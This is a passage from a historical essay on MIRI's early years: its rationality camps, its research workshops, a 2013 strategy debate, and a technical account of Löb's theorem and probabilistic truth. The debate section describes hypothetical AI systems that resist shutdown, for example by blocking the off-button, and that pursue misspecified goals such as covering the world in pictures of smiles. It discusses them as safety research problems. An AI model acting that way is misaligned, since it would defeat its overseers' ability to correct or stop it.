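where k is another constant. If p is zero, technology now grows by the same percentage every year. If p is even slightly above zero, the percentage keeps rising and A becomes infinite at a finite date. In practice something that the equation leaves out, such as energy or the time that experiments take, would become the limit first. If p is negative, growth slows down after all. *Economic consequences of AGI*, a short introduction to the subject, describes the same feedback loop in words, but the loop alone does not settle how fast growth would be. That depends on p, and nobody knows what p is for research as a whole.

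Shulman had at least two more papers at ECAP that year. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examined a popular argument for human-level AI before 2060. The argument is that computers as powerful as a brain will be cheap within a few decades, and that programmers will then need at most two more decades to write the software. The institute doubted the second step. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) suspected in a general overview, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, that AI was mainly a software problem and would need new insight. That would push the date back, but it is not entirely reassuring, because hardware would keep getting cheaper in the meantime and whoever finally wrote the program could run a great many copies of it at once.

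The other paper was about Yudkowsky's abandoned belief that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) considered three reasons an AI might treat people well: it gained by doing so, it had acquired a lasting benevolent disposition, or it valued human welfare for its own sake. They argued that each was either too weak or unlikely to arise unless somebody deliberately designed for it. Self-interest, for instance, protects people only while they have something the AI needs.

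The Uncertain Future, the fellows' 2009 site that combined visitors' own probability estimates, was another attempt to make such arguments explicit. Suppose a visitor gives a 50 per cent chance that good enough hardware will exist by 2040, a 60 per cent chance that somebody will then have written the software, and a 10 per cent chance that a catastrophe will stop the work first. The chance of human-level AI by 2040 is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9, or 27 per cent. This result is only as reliable as the estimates, but a visitor who had felt nearly certain of human-level AI by 2040 would have to revise either that belief or at least one estimate.

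### Karnofsky asks for something impressive

Work of this kind did not satisfy Karnofsky when he interviewed the staff in February 2011. He was looking for impressive achievements, by which he meant things many people had tried to do and few had managed, such as a patent, a strong publication or a product that sells. The institute's publications were in philosophy, which he thought was of questionable relevance. He wanted the staff to hold themselves to some standard other than their own intuitions, though he did not claim that the work on Friendly AI itself required patents.

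The staff said they were already trying. Salamon and Shulman were working on academic publications, and Peter de Blanc had submitted a paper to that year's conference on general AI, which Google was hosting. Vassar hoped to start a Persistent Problems Group, in which recognised experts would make sense of confusing research on subjects like nutrition, to show that the institute's people were good at thinking. The staff also named supporters such as Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal of the institute's ideas and became a donor when he found none. They mentioned Flare as an example of their changes of direction. Yudkowsky had been creating this programming language until he decided it was the wrong problem.

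The staff were less willing to produce patents or products, because knowledge useful for building general AI could help somebody build an unsafe one first. Karnofsky replied that a group with unique insights should be able to sell something harmless along the way, such as better speech recognition or translation, and would gain money and prestige. The staff disagreed but said they were still discussing it. Their worry was reasonable for a real breakthrough in AI, but acting on it left outsiders unable to tell whether the group was keeping discoveries to itself or had not made any.

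Some LessWrong readers felt the same way. In the June discussion, one promised the institute $10 for every peer-reviewed paper it published and $20 for a technical one on Friendly AI design, but doubted they would have to pay even once in the next fifty years.

### Ten weeks or one

The institute's new programme did little to answer Karnofsky, because its main purpose was to train people. Murray announced it on LessWrong in *Rationality Boot Camp*, promising ten weeks of practice in mental skills. Six days a week, participants would get up, meditate, cook, go to lectures and exercise together. They would practise betting at the right odds, learn to draw in order to notice details they had previously missed, and make requests they expected people to refuse, an exercise called Rejection Therapy. Some would finish the summer at Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert. As with the fellows,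 the institute paid for food, housing and flights.

One reader calculated that ten weeks on an army timetable came to 660 hours of training. An ordinary college course has 42 hours of classes, so Murray needed enough material for nearly sixteen courses. The reader advised him to try a week first, and wondered why he had used soldiers as his model when monks would have been closer to what he described.

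The institute did run a one-week version, partly because the building it had rented for the Boot Camp came with a free week at the beginning, and partly because many readers had said they could not spare a whole summer. Salamon announced the *Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk* for 28 May to 4 June 2011. It attracted 112 applications for just over twenty places, while the Boot Camp had ten. It ended only four days before the Boot Camp's first classes, which left Murray little time to change the Boot Camp in response.

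The mini-camp's plan had sixteen three-hour sessions. Eight were on rationality, including rough numerical estimates and the use of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. Five were on social skills, such as body language and fashion, with trips to clothes shops. Three were on existential risk. Salamon wrote that the institute needed people who could train to do research, pay for it or use their influence in other ways.

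One evening some participants tried to calculate how much good a donor could do by paying for papers on AI safety. They assumed that a single researcher, chosen at random, would make the key discovery in AI, and that humanity would survive if that researcher took safety seriously. They put the risk from AI at 10 per cent, guessed that a hundred good papers would convince 30 per cent of researchers, and priced each paper at $100,000. On these figures, one dollar lowers the risk by 0.1 × 0.3 ÷ (100 × 100,000), or three in a billion. The participant who wrote up the calculation on LessWrong multiplied this by the seven billion people alive and got a little over two lives per dollar, but the correct answer is 21.

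The assumptions were a bigger problem than the arithmetic. Yudkowsky, who had not been there, objected that a researcher who cares about safety still has to know how to build a safe AI, which may require a completely different design. He argued that if the researcher gives up instead, the next one in line builds the dangerous version. Another commenter said careless projects have an advantage because they can move faster, and thought many of the same assumptions also made the institute's own plan to build a safe AI look too promising. The participant had expected the estimate to be too high, but not by orders of magnitude. The participant planned to write about AI safety and to give the institute money after becoming rich.

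The Boot Camp began on 8 June. One participant's blog post, *The first four days* (2011), describes an enjoyable but uneven start. Murray taught meditation. A class on "non-violent communication", a method of talking about feelings without blame, made the participant suspicious because its teacher made strong claims with little research behind them. For Rejection Therapy, the participant asked several people to swap T-shirts and asked for free ice cream in at least three shops. The participant found this fun but could not see how it would help.

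Salamon's classes were better received. In one game, everyone guessed the answer to an obscure trivia question, explained their reasoning to the group and then guessed again. The aim was to feel what it is like to change your mind by the right amount. Muehlhauser had people stare into each other's eyes for fifteen minutes to make them comfortable with eye contact, and the participant looked away five times.

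Salamon read the post and suggested trying each exercise wholeheartedly first and judging it later, since it is hard to learn a skill while wondering whether the lesson is silly. This is sensible advice for a student, but she also wrote that the institute was running the camp mostly to learn how to run such programmes, and for that it needed people who would notice when an exercise did nothing.

### Measuring the results

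Murray had promised to run A/B tests, in which a teacher gives two groups different versions of a lesson and compares the results. This would have been difficult with ten people living in one house, because each test would have compared about five people with five of their housemates, and only a very large difference would have stood out from chance. The blogger noted that nobody kept proper records of the guesses in Salamon's trivia game, though these would have shown whether people's second guesses were better. The organisers also said they would write a detailed curriculum and a postmortem, and expected to publish most of both.

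The institute planned a more serious test for the mini-camp. Participants and a control group filled in a long anonymous survey about their income, happiness, anxiety and friendships, and both groups were to answer it again a year later. The controls were applicants who had passed the first round of selection but not the last. Salamon and her colleagues had discussed choosing at random among the good applicants, but decided to admit the 25 people they most wanted.

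A reader objected that this was hardly a control group. If the participants did better over the following year, that could be because the institute had picked more promising people. Salamon agreed that the choice made the data worse. She had noted which rejected applicants came closest to getting in, and could check whether they looked more like the participants or the other rejected applicants. That would help a little, but with so few people near the cutoff it could not have replaced a random draw.

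On the last day of the mini-camp, participants completed a survey on a scale from zero to ten. The average scores were 9.3 for being glad they came, 6.9 for expecting their lives to go significantly differently and 6.9 for having become more rational. The first score is good evidence that people enjoyed the week. The other two are much weaker evidence, since participants couldn't yet observe how their lives would change. A former visiting fellow told LessWrong's readers that the house had felt life-changing too, but that most of the effects had faded within some months, although the fellow was somewhat happier in the long run.

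The institute advertised its next camps in the spring of 2012, shortly before the one-year comparison was due. *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness* cited the same exit survey and some testimonials as evidence that people would be glad they came, but gave no results from the A/B tests. Those results do not seem to have come out later either, and it is unclear what became of the comparison. To their credit, the organisers posted participants' complaints when a reader asked for them. One 2011 participant, who worked at the games company Valve, reported that he dressed better, was more relaxed among strangers and had persuaded himself to want children. Salamon told readers who wanted proof that the camps would change their lives to wait for a later year, and admitted that such proof might never exist.

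### The Center for Applied Rationality

The 2012 camps were no longer free. A place cost $650 for three days or $1,500 for about a week, and the teachers were Yudkowsky, Salamon, Muehlhauser, Julia Galef, Andrew Critch and Michael Smith. The staff were accepting a loss of at least $8,000 a camp to get the training started. A three-day camp included four nights at a retreat centre, at $90 or more a night, which left at most $290 per person, or about $7,000 from 25 participants. The advertisement put the preparation at more than a month's work for five people, most of them on $3,000 a month.

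Training had become a full-time job for several people, and in 2012 it moved to a separate nonprofit, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). In the spring advertisement for teachers and curriculum designers, it appears as CMR, the initials of an earlier name. Its founders included Salamon, Galef, Critch and Smith. CFAR could now teach people who had no interest in AI and charge them for it.

The institute kept the research but had very few people to do it. According to a commenter in the discussion where Shulman reported on the papers, Yudkowsky's Friendly AI team in June 2011 consisted of himself and Marcello Herreshoff. The commenter said most of the team's chance of success would have to come from recruiting others.

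## How the research workshops chose and used their participants

The first research workshop, held at the institute's Berkeley headquarters in November 2012, had four participants: Yudkowsky, Herreshoff, Paul Christiano, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mihály Bárász, a mathematician at Google. According to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the week was mainly a test of how large a Friendly AI team should be and whether the group's problem was tractable. The staff thought there was only a small chance of a significant result, but the participants got one, which they judged to be worth one to three papers. Within five months the institute had made mathematics its main work.

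### Selling the Singularity Summit

Part of the money for this change came from the sale of the Singularity Summit, the institute's conference. Muehlhauser told supporters in MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013) that Singularity University, a Silicon Valley school that taught business people about fast-moving technology, had approached the institute about the conference in late 2011 and completed the purchase a year later. The sale included the institute's name and web domain. In Singularity University's press release (2012), Muehlhauser said he was looking for mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists to hire. He later called the proceeds "a sizable chunk of funding" but did not give the price.

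The institute put most of the proceeds into a separate fund for Friendly AI researchers, so it still needed donations for daily operations. In its *2012 Winter Matching Challenge* (2012), MIRI asked supporters for $115,000, which eight larger donors had promised to match. One was Bárász, who had just attended the workshop. Another was Michael Blume, almost certainly the former visiting fellow who had left physics and then decided to earn money for the institute.

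The institute no longer had a conference to run, and it had no training camps either, now that CFAR was independent. Muehlhauser told supporters that it was time to say "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". He argued that twelve years of building a community had produced enough qualified researchers, and that the institute could hire them if it had the money.

### The case for mathematics

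By April 2013 the staff were less sure about hiring. In the strategy that MIRI (2013) published that month, after consulting more than twenty outsiders, they wrote that they might not hire any mathematicians that year. They were short of money for salaries, and they first wanted to find out which people and which ways of working produced results. A workshop for four to eight people would cost about $5,000, as much as running the visiting fellows' house for ten days. Starting with workshops was sensible, because the institute would lose only a week if it invited the wrong person, rather than the years it could lose by hiring them.

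The staff chose mathematics over the institute's other work for several reasons. They saw less need for public outreach now that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and a new centre at Cambridge were doing it with the prestige of famous universities. They also thought that they and others had written enough introductions to the subject. Strategy research, which asks how AI will develop and what people can usefully do about it now, still seemed very valuable to them, but it was hard to buy because few people knew enough to contribute. Newcomers could not easily catch up because most of the existing analysis was not in writing. Carl Shulman would spend nearly all of 2013 on strategy, but it would get only a minority of the research budget.

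Friendly AI involved both philosophical and mathematical problems. MIRI said the philosophical ones, such as how to extrapolate human values, were so confusing that nobody could yet state them clearly. The staff hoped these would eventually become mathematical problems, as the question of how to define information did when Claude Shannon answered it in 1948. Until then, they preferred problems that a mathematician could understand quickly and might enjoy without sharing any of the institute's views about AI. They were encouraged when the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers commented on a draft of their first result within hours of its appearance online, though one comment is thin evidence of academic interest. At the end of the year, Muehlhauser reported that the workshops had led to less independent work on Friendly AI than he had hoped.

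His more personal reason, which he gave at the October 2013 meeting with three outsiders, was that technical work attracted very intelligent people. He wanted the smartest people in the world to work on the technical problems and then think about strategy. He was getting some workshop participants to join a reading group on the draft of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about AI strategy. He also expected that some strategic facts could be learned only by trying to design a safe AI. One example was how many designs close to a Friendly AI would be worse for people than an AI that was indifferent to them.

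This was a roundabout way to get help with strategy, since someone who comes to work on a logic problem may well leave interested only in logic. If strategy lacked able people, the institute could have held workshops on strategy itself.

### Seven workshops and 35 people

Several workshops dealt with the Löbian obstacle, which is that an agent relying on proofs cannot fully trust a successor that uses the same proof system. This follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Another common theme was logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about mathematical statements whose truth is fixed but not yet worked out. The numbers in the table come from the attendance lists in MIRI's *Research Workshops* and include Yudkowsky.

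| Dates | Place | Present | Theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–18 November 2012 | Berkeley | 4 | Using probability to get around the Löbian obstacle |
| 3–24 April 2013 | Berkeley | 12 | Several open problems at once |
| 8–14 July 2013 | Berkeley | 8 | The Löbian obstacle and logical uncertainty |
| 7–13 September 2013 | Berkeley | 11 | Decision theory |
| 23–29 November 2013 | Oxford | 11 | Agents that reason about themselves; logical uncertainty |
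| 14–20 December 2013 | Berkeley | 13 | The Löbian obstacle; combining logic and probability |
| 3–11 May 2014 | Berkeley | 9 | Various Friendly AI problems |

The seven workshops had 68 places, filled by 35 people. Yudkowsky attended all seven, 14 others came more than once, and 20 came once. Christiano and Benja Fallenstein, a mathematics student who had written about logical uncertainty on LessWrong, came to five each. Bárász and Herreshoff came to four each. The 15 people who came repeatedly filled 48 of the 68 places, so the workshops were both regular meetings of a small research group and a way to try out newcomers.

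Twelve people took part in the April workshop, but fewer were there for most of its three weeks. MIRI had planned for all twelve to work together until 11 April, after which the four from the first workshop would continue alone. In the end, five people stayed for the whole workshop.

### Who got in

The institute opened an application form in June 2013 and had received 227 serious applications by the end of the year, according to Muehlhauser's review of 2013 for MIRI. His count left out spam and people who clearly could not do mathematical research. The staff had not finished assessing 47 of the applications. They had judged 60 of the other 180 applicants promising, and 23 of those 60 attended a workshop that year. About half of the 23 had previously had little or no contact with the institute. Muehlhauser did not explain how the staff decided who was promising.

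All 35 people on the attendance lists came to at least one workshop in 2013, twelve more than Muehlhauser's figure of 23. The date of the form very probably explains the difference. Twelve people had already come by April, before the form existed, and the other 23 first came in July or later. If these are Muehlhauser's 23, his applicants included people the institute already knew. Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, and the independent researcher Gary Drescher first came in September, but both had attended the institute's decision theory workshop in 2010. In that case, the form brought in about a dozen new people, which is still a good result for an institute that had drawn most of its earlier recruits from its own readers.

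Fifteen of the 35 had doctorates, nine of them in mathematics and four in computer science. Three were women, and three held university posts at the level of assistant professor or above. Nearly all were under 30 and had published little. Herreshoff was fairly typical of the talent the institute liked. He had twice been a finalist in a national programming contest and had published a result in combinatorics while still at school. Muehlhauser now wanted more experienced people, who would know the related results and how to get a paper through peer review. In his 2012 appeal, he had put mathematical talent first.

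People could also prepare for the workshops by studying on their own. In March 2013 MIRI published a list of recommended courses for its future mathematicians, and by the end of the year the list had attracted more visitors than the donations page. About a dozen people contacted MIRI about it. Nate Soares, a programmer at Google, worked through several of the textbooks and came to the December workshop. Muehlhauser thought Soares could not have taken part without them.

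### A week on open problems

Each of the 2013 workshops began with a day or two of tutorials on its open problems. The tutorials mattered because about half the participants might be new to the subject, and newcomers had only five or six days left to contribute. Seven people came only for the first day, including the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb and the mathematician Nik Weaver.

In a post that MIRI quoted in its April newsletter, Yudkowsky recalled that Christiano arrived at the first workshop with an idea, and the four participants spent most of the week proving that one version after another would not work. By the end, they had a version that looked as if it might.

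Muehlhauser used the April workshop partly to try out as many people and problems as he could, to see which problems were the most tractable and who was likely to contribute in future. It went well, and three problems stood out, including one about programs that cooperate and one about self-trust. About fifty people also attended a party in San Francisco to celebrate the institute's new name. Qiaochu Yuan, a mathematics student at Berkeley, explained the Löbian obstacle to the guests, and poster boards were available for any researcher who wanted to explain something else.

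After that the institute held shorter workshops with narrower subjects. All but the July workshop, which kept to eight people, were larger than the staff had planned in April. Muehlhauser thought July had produced less progress per day than April. He asked first-time participants to rate how happy they were that they had come, from zero to ten, and the median was 8.5. Like the mini-camp's exit survey, this shows that people enjoyed the week. Their later attendance is better evidence, because coming back took another week of their time. Of the 34 people other than Yudkowsky, 14 came back.

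The institute also had to get the results written up, and many of the visiting fellows' papers had stalled at this step. One paper on the Löbian obstacle had taken about two months of researchers' time. To save Yudkowsky from writing more such papers, the staff tried having him post his rough thoughts on an open problem to a Facebook group, and Robby Bensinger and several others turned them into clearer posts for LessWrong. From December 2013, workshop participants wrote up their results straight away as short technical reports. The December workshop, which built on the one in Oxford three weeks earlier, led to seven of them. A short report is a much smaller achievement than a journal article, but it let other people read what the group had done.

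### Mathematicians or AI researchers

On 27 October 2013, between the September and November workshops, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met three sceptics: Holden Karnofsky; Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford who had attended the April workshop; and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford and later the head of the AI company Anthropic. Karnofsky had asked for the meeting because the three kept telling one another that the institute had a bad strategy, though he admitted that he did not really know what it was doing or why. The transcript runs to 62 pages. Steinhardt drafted a summary, but Yudkowsky thought it expressed his views poorly and supplied his own wording. MIRI (2014) published the two versions side by side.

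Steinhardt thought Muehlhauser's remark about attracting the most intelligent people was too simple, because people have different skills and mathematicians might not have the right ones. Karnofsky suspected the institute was talking to whichever academics would pay attention to it. He wanted it to spend more time with people in Steinhardt's field, who actually worked on AI. He thought the problem was too hard for a team Yudkowsky trained himself and needed a whole field of brilliant people, like the one working on string theory.

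Yudkowsky said he would like this plan much more if he could imagine how everyone might learn to build a Friendly AI without somebody using the same knowledge to build an unsafe one five years earlier. Karnofsky replied that governments had restricted dangerous technologies before. The dispute puzzled Muehlhauser, who thought of much of his daily work as an attempt to engage academics. As far as he could see, the only disagreement was about which academics to engage.

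Yudkowsky also doubted that most academics could do the work. When people proposed a design for a Friendly AI, he said, they rarely went on to ask how it might fail, as any expert in computer security would. Steinhardt answered that his adviser was always telling him to criticise his own ideas more, and that colleagues can point out problems a researcher misses. Amodei pointed out that all Yudkowsky's examples came from Friendly AI, which had hardly any experts. Karnofsky thought people said foolish things about it because they had only considered it casually, and that they would do better once they took it seriously.

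Karnofsky's explanation seems more likely, since newcomers to any subject propose things that experts have already ruled out. Yudkowsky partly conceded, saying that, on reflection, his conviction that the problem was very hard, more than self-criticism, had kept him from expecting his first ideas to be right. He did not claim to know why others had made so little progress, and said he would believe that someone had the skill when he saw it. He thought Fallenstein, who had been working on the problems for many weeks, might be acquiring it.

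They also disagreed about how to hand over a problem. Amodei thought the institute could explain in ordinary English what it wanted and why it mattered, and academics could turn this into mathematics, as they are trained to do. Yudkowsky would have been delighted if that worked but did not expect it to. He thought he had to solve 50 to 80 per cent of a problem before anyone else could take it up. Steinhardt agreed that handing over partly solved problems would get more people involved, since it amounted to offering them an easy paper.

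This makes the institute's choice of mathematicians easier to understand. A young mathematician can make progress in a week on a precise logic problem that is already half solved. An AI researcher might have been better at finding the right problem, but would first have had to accept that a problem existed.

Even so, the plan had a serious weakness, which Muehlhauser described in a follow-up conversation with Steinhardt (MIRI, 2014). He had learned from the workshops that it was very important for people to ask how an AI would use a result. He said that those who treated the problems as interesting puzzles could work all day on something very close to what the institute needed and produce nothing of value to it. Yet nine months earlier, the staff had seen it as an advantage of mathematics that people could enjoy the problems without caring about AI.

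In another exchange in October, Yudkowsky remarked that neural networks had lost out to other methods. Steinhardt, astonished, told him they were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky then distinguished the newer deep networks from the older kind, whose admirers had seemed to him proud of not understanding how they worked. Neural networks later became the basis of nearly all advanced AI, so Karnofsky's advice to talk to more people from Steinhardt's field looks good in hindsight.

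### Was self-reference the right problem?

The meeting also covered the institute's choice of subject. Steinhardt did not accept that AI researchers generally regarded reflection, meaning an AI's reasoning about itself, as an important problem. He expected logic-based methods to fail long before human-level AI, and thought statistical methods could be very reliable without strong assumptions.

Yudkowsky accepted statistical methods for most of a system but worried about using them for the part that rewrites the AI. A test on 10,000 past cases is a good guide to the next one only if the next one is of the same kind, and an AI that becomes far more capable will face cases unlike any in the test. He imagined an AI that has always made people happy, but whose programmers do not realise that it is aiming at smiles. Once it is powerful enough, it covers the world in pictures of smiling faces. Steinhardt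 and Amodei found this implausible, because an AI with such a crude grasp of happiness would fail at much simpler tasks first. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would fully understand the difference between happiness and smiles, and that it was the programmers who would have misunderstood its aim.

Yudkowsky also argued that mistakes about goals are worse than mistakes about facts because they are harder to detect. An AI that believes things fall upwards will soon make bad predictions, and the rest of the system can notice and correct the error. If a rewrite changes a tenth of the AI's goals, no observation will show that the new ones are wrong. These errors would also accumulate. If each rewrite independently had a 0.1 per cent chance of damaging the goals, the chance that they survived 1,000 rewrites would be 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. He therefore wanted the core of the system to give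 something close to a mathematical proof that each rewrite was safe, even if everything around it used probabilities.

Steinhardt doubted that an AI would have such a core. He said that no small part of the brain makes all its decisions, and that a person can lose a piece of it and still function. If an AI also lacked such a core, a single faulty change might do much less harm than Yudkowsky feared. The calculation above is sound, but it applies only to an AI that rewrites itself many times with no later check on its goals, and neither man could show that future AI would be like that.

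Steinhardt was then surprised to learn that Yudkowsky thought the Löbian obstacle might not be an obstacle at all. He had heard Yudkowsky call it "not a big obstacle" several times and had taken him to mean a minor one. Yudkowsky thought a future theory of AI might avoid it entirely, or it might have a simple solution that nobody had thought of. He valued it because it was a precise example of something people did not know how to do, and because others could work on it, whereas most of Friendly AI was still too vague to give to anybody. If the obstacle did prove irrelevant, he still hoped the work would teach people something about reflection.

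This is a respectable way to begin a new field, but a group that picks problems because they are precise may end up answering the wrong questions. Steinhardt was much more excited about how an AI, even with unlimited computing power, could learn a goal that nobody had written down for it. Yudkowsky agreed that this mattered and sketched his own version, in which the AI learns what people want from their brains without gaining a reason to rewrite those brains, but he had nothing on the subject as precise as the Löbian obstacle.

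They tried to make one other problem precise during the conversation. Yudkowsky asked for an AI that keeps its shutdown button working while it rewrites itself. Steinhardt suggested a program that reads an input every thousand steps and stops if the input is a one. Yudkowsky said this described only the machine the AI was running on, and that an AI with goals would build itself another machine as soon as it could. An AI that wants to stack red blocks as high as possible, for instance, would end up with a lower stack if it shut down. Steinhardt added a rule that the AI must always shut down when the signal comes. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would then put a hand in front of the button so that the signal never came. Steinhardt agreed this was the hard part, but he thought it depended on several other problems and would have started with one of those. Yudkowsky suspected Steinhardt was putting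 the problem off because nobody had yet stated it precisely enough.

In the January follow-up, Steinhardt told Muehlhauser that he did not expect decision theory to be relevant to AI safety. He suggested working on how to turn what people intuitively want from a system into formal requirements, a hard problem that few people were working on, and on tools for interpreting what an AI has learned. Muehlhauser was himself unsure about the institute's choices. He thought program synthesis, in which software writes programs that provably meet a specification, might be even more useful than decision theory.

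MIRI nevertheless kept working on its existing problems. In May 2014 it brought nine veterans back to Berkeley to continue that work. It held its first workshop for people with a machine learning background in August 2016.

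## November 2012: a definition of truth that uses probabilities

Yudkowsky, Christiano, Herreshoff and Bárász spent their week in November 2012 on a problem that arises when an AI checks its own improvements. Suppose an AI rewrites itself only when it can prove that the new version is safe. The new version will be more capable, so the old one cannot predict everything it will do. The old version has to rely on something more general, such as the fact that the new one will also act only on proofs. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules out trusting the new version for this reason.

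### Löb's theorem

A formal system consists of axioms and rules so exact that a computer can check every step of a proof. Logicians can encode sentences as numbers, so a system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can express statements about its own proofs. Löb's theorem applies to any reasonable system T of this kind and any statement S. If T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T proves S.

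T can prove "if T proves this statement, then the statement is true" only for statements that it can prove anyway, even though anyone who uses T presumably thinks that what it proves is true.

Quinn Maurmann, who hosted a workshop on MIRI's research in Seattle, introduced the proof with a joke about Santa Claus in *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* (2014). Suppose the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists" is true. Then its condition holds, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists, which is what the sentence claims. The sentence is therefore true, so Santa Claus exists, and the same argument would prove any other claim.

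Löb's proof follows this argument with "T proves" in place of "is true". Let □S mean "T proves S", and let the arrow → mean "if … then". Suppose that T proves □S → S, and let L be a sentence that T proves equivalent to □L → S.

1. T proves L → (□L → S), and it can also prove that it does so, because a proof is a finite object that T can check.
2. T can chain proofs together, so T proves □L → (□□L → □S).
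3. T proves □L → □□L, because checking a proof of L yields a proof that L is provable.
4. From steps 2 and 3, T proves □L → □S.
5. From the assumption that □S → S, T proves □L → S.
6. Step 5 is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
7. T therefore proves □L.
8. From steps 5 and 7, T proves S.

The argument uses the assumption only at step 5. Without it, the argument stops at "if T proves L, then T proves S", which doesn't establish that Santa Claus exists.

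Now take an agent that performs an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule, and it would like to argue like this:

1. The successor will take an action only if T proves "this action is safe".
2. If T proves that an action is safe, the action is safe.
3. So everything the successor does will be safe.

The agent can establish the first line by reading the successor's code, but the second line is a problem. By Löb's theorem, T proves it for a particular action only if T already proves that action safe. An agent that could prove the second line for all actions at once could therefore prove every action safe, including the disastrous ones. The alternative is to check each of the successor's future actions in advance, but then there is little point in building a more capable successor.

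This is the Löbian obstacle. Programmers could add the second line to T as a new axiom, but the result would be a stronger system, and an agent that used it would have the same problem with a successor that also used it.

### The liar

An agent might avoid talking about proofs and argue instead that its successor's beliefs are true. To do that, it needs a way to express truth in its own language. In 1936 the Polish logician Alfred Tarski showed that no consistent language strong enough for arithmetic contains a formula True(x) that holds for exactly the language's own true sentences.

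The proof uses the liar sentence, "This sentence is false." If the language had a formula defining its own truth, one could write a sentence G that is equivalent to "G is not true". If G is true, then it is not true. If G is not true, then "G is not true" holds, so G is true. Both cases are contradictions, so the formula cannot exist.

According to the paper's introduction, which MIRI quoted in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), logicians usually respond in one of two ways. The more popular is to discuss the truth of one language in a second, richer language, whose truth then needs a third, and so on. This is not much use to an agent that wants to reason about itself, because no language it uses can discuss its own truth. The other is to let some sentences be neither true nor false. The four found this unsatisfying because such a language contains no test for whether a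 sentence is undefined, and there is no limit on how many are. Many sentences that matter to an agent thinking about itself lose their truth values, not only odd ones like the liar.

### Replacing truth with probability

In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), the four assigned probabilities to sentences instead. A language cannot contain its own truth formula, but they proved that it can contain a symbol for its own probabilities and describe them almost perfectly.

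They first defined what it means to give a mathematical sentence a probability. The axioms of T do not settle every question, so they hold in many different mathematical worlds, or models. If each model has a weight, and the weights add up to 1, the probability of a sentence is the total weight of the models in which it is true. Probabilities assigned in this way are *coherent*. Every theorem of T has probability 1, every contradiction has probability 0, and sentences that T leaves open may fall in between.

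One can also recognise a coherent assignment without mentioning models. It gives tautologies probability 1, it gives equivalent sentences the same probability, and for any two sentences φ and ψ it satisfies

P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ)

We can see why this is enough by going through all the sentences in order. Whenever our earlier choices don't settle a sentence, we add either the sentence or its negation at random, with their probabilities under P conditional on those choices. The result is a complete and consistent description of a mathematical world, and it contains φ with probability P(φ).

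The next step is to add the symbol P to the language, so that sentences can mention their own probabilities. Coherence does not guarantee that the system describes itself correctly. Nate Soares gave an example in *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, which he wrote shortly before his first workshop. A coherent system could give φ probability 1 and also be certain that φ does not have probability 1. ("Certain" here just means that the system assigns probability 1.)

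The four therefore required a reflection principle. For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1

P('φ'), with quotation marks, is part of a sentence inside the language, while P(φ) is the probability that the system assigns to φ. If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that P('φ') does. If P(φ) is 0.3, for example, the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that P('φ') lies between 0.2999 and 0.30001, but not necessarily to the statement that it is exactly 0.3.

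The principle also works in the other direction. If the system assigns any positive probability to the claim that P('φ') is at least 0.9, then P(φ) is at least 0.9. Otherwise P(φ) would be below 0.9, and the system would assign probability 1 to that fact.

### What happens to the liar

Let G be the sentence "The probability of G is less than 1."

If P(G) were less than 1, the reflection principle would require the system to assign probability 1 to the statement that P('G') is less than 1. That statement is equivalent to G, so P(G) would be 1, a contradiction. P(G) must therefore be 1.

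The system assigns probability 1 to G, and so also to the claim that P('G') is less than 1. That claim is false, because P('G') is exactly 1, but the system's error is only infinitesimal, meaning above zero but smaller than any positive fraction. The reflection principle makes the system assign probability 1 to the claims that P('G') is more than 0.99, more than 0.9999, and so on for every fraction below 1, but never to a claim about its exact value. All of these claims are compatible with P('G') being less than 1 by an infinitesimal amount.

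If the principle used ≤ instead of <, one could set both a and b to 1. Since P(G) is 1, the system would then have to be certain that P('G') is exactly 1, which makes G false, so P(G) would be 0. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) contains a proof of the same limit in another setting. The proof starts from a small set of basic principles and adds the rule that anything with probability 1 is certain to have probability 1. A liar sentence then produces a contradiction in a few lines.

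Other thresholds behave in much the same way. If G is the sentence "The probability of G is less than 0.3", its probability must be 0.3. If it were lower, the system would assign G a probability of 1, and if it were higher, a probability of 0. At 0.3, the system assigns a 30 per cent chance that P('G') is very slightly below 0.3.

Maurmann noticed that the reflection principle does not determine the probability of the opposite kind of sentence, "The probability of this sentence is more than 0.3", which can be 0, 0.3 or 1. In ordinary logic, Löb's theorem settles the corresponding case by showing that a sentence that states its own provability is provable.

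### Why a suitable assignment exists

The four still had to prove that some assignment of probabilities satisfies the principle for all sentences at once. They did so using Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which concerns functions that send each point to a set of points.

For any coherent assignment Q, there is a list of all the true statements of the form "Q gives φ a probability strictly between a and b". Q's collection consists of every coherent assignment that is certain of everything on this list when the symbol P is read as a name for Q. The assignments in the collection describe Q correctly. There is always at least one, because the symbol P can be made to stand for Q in any model of T. The four needed an assignment that belongs to its own collection and so describes itself correctly.

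Kakutani's theorem guarantees an assignment that describes itself if the space of coherent assignments and the collections meet certain conditions. The space must be compact and convex, so that any weighted average of two coherent assignments is also coherent. The collections must also be convex and have a closed graph, which means that if a sequence of assignments approaches a limit, and assignments that describe them also approach a limit, then the second limit describes the first.

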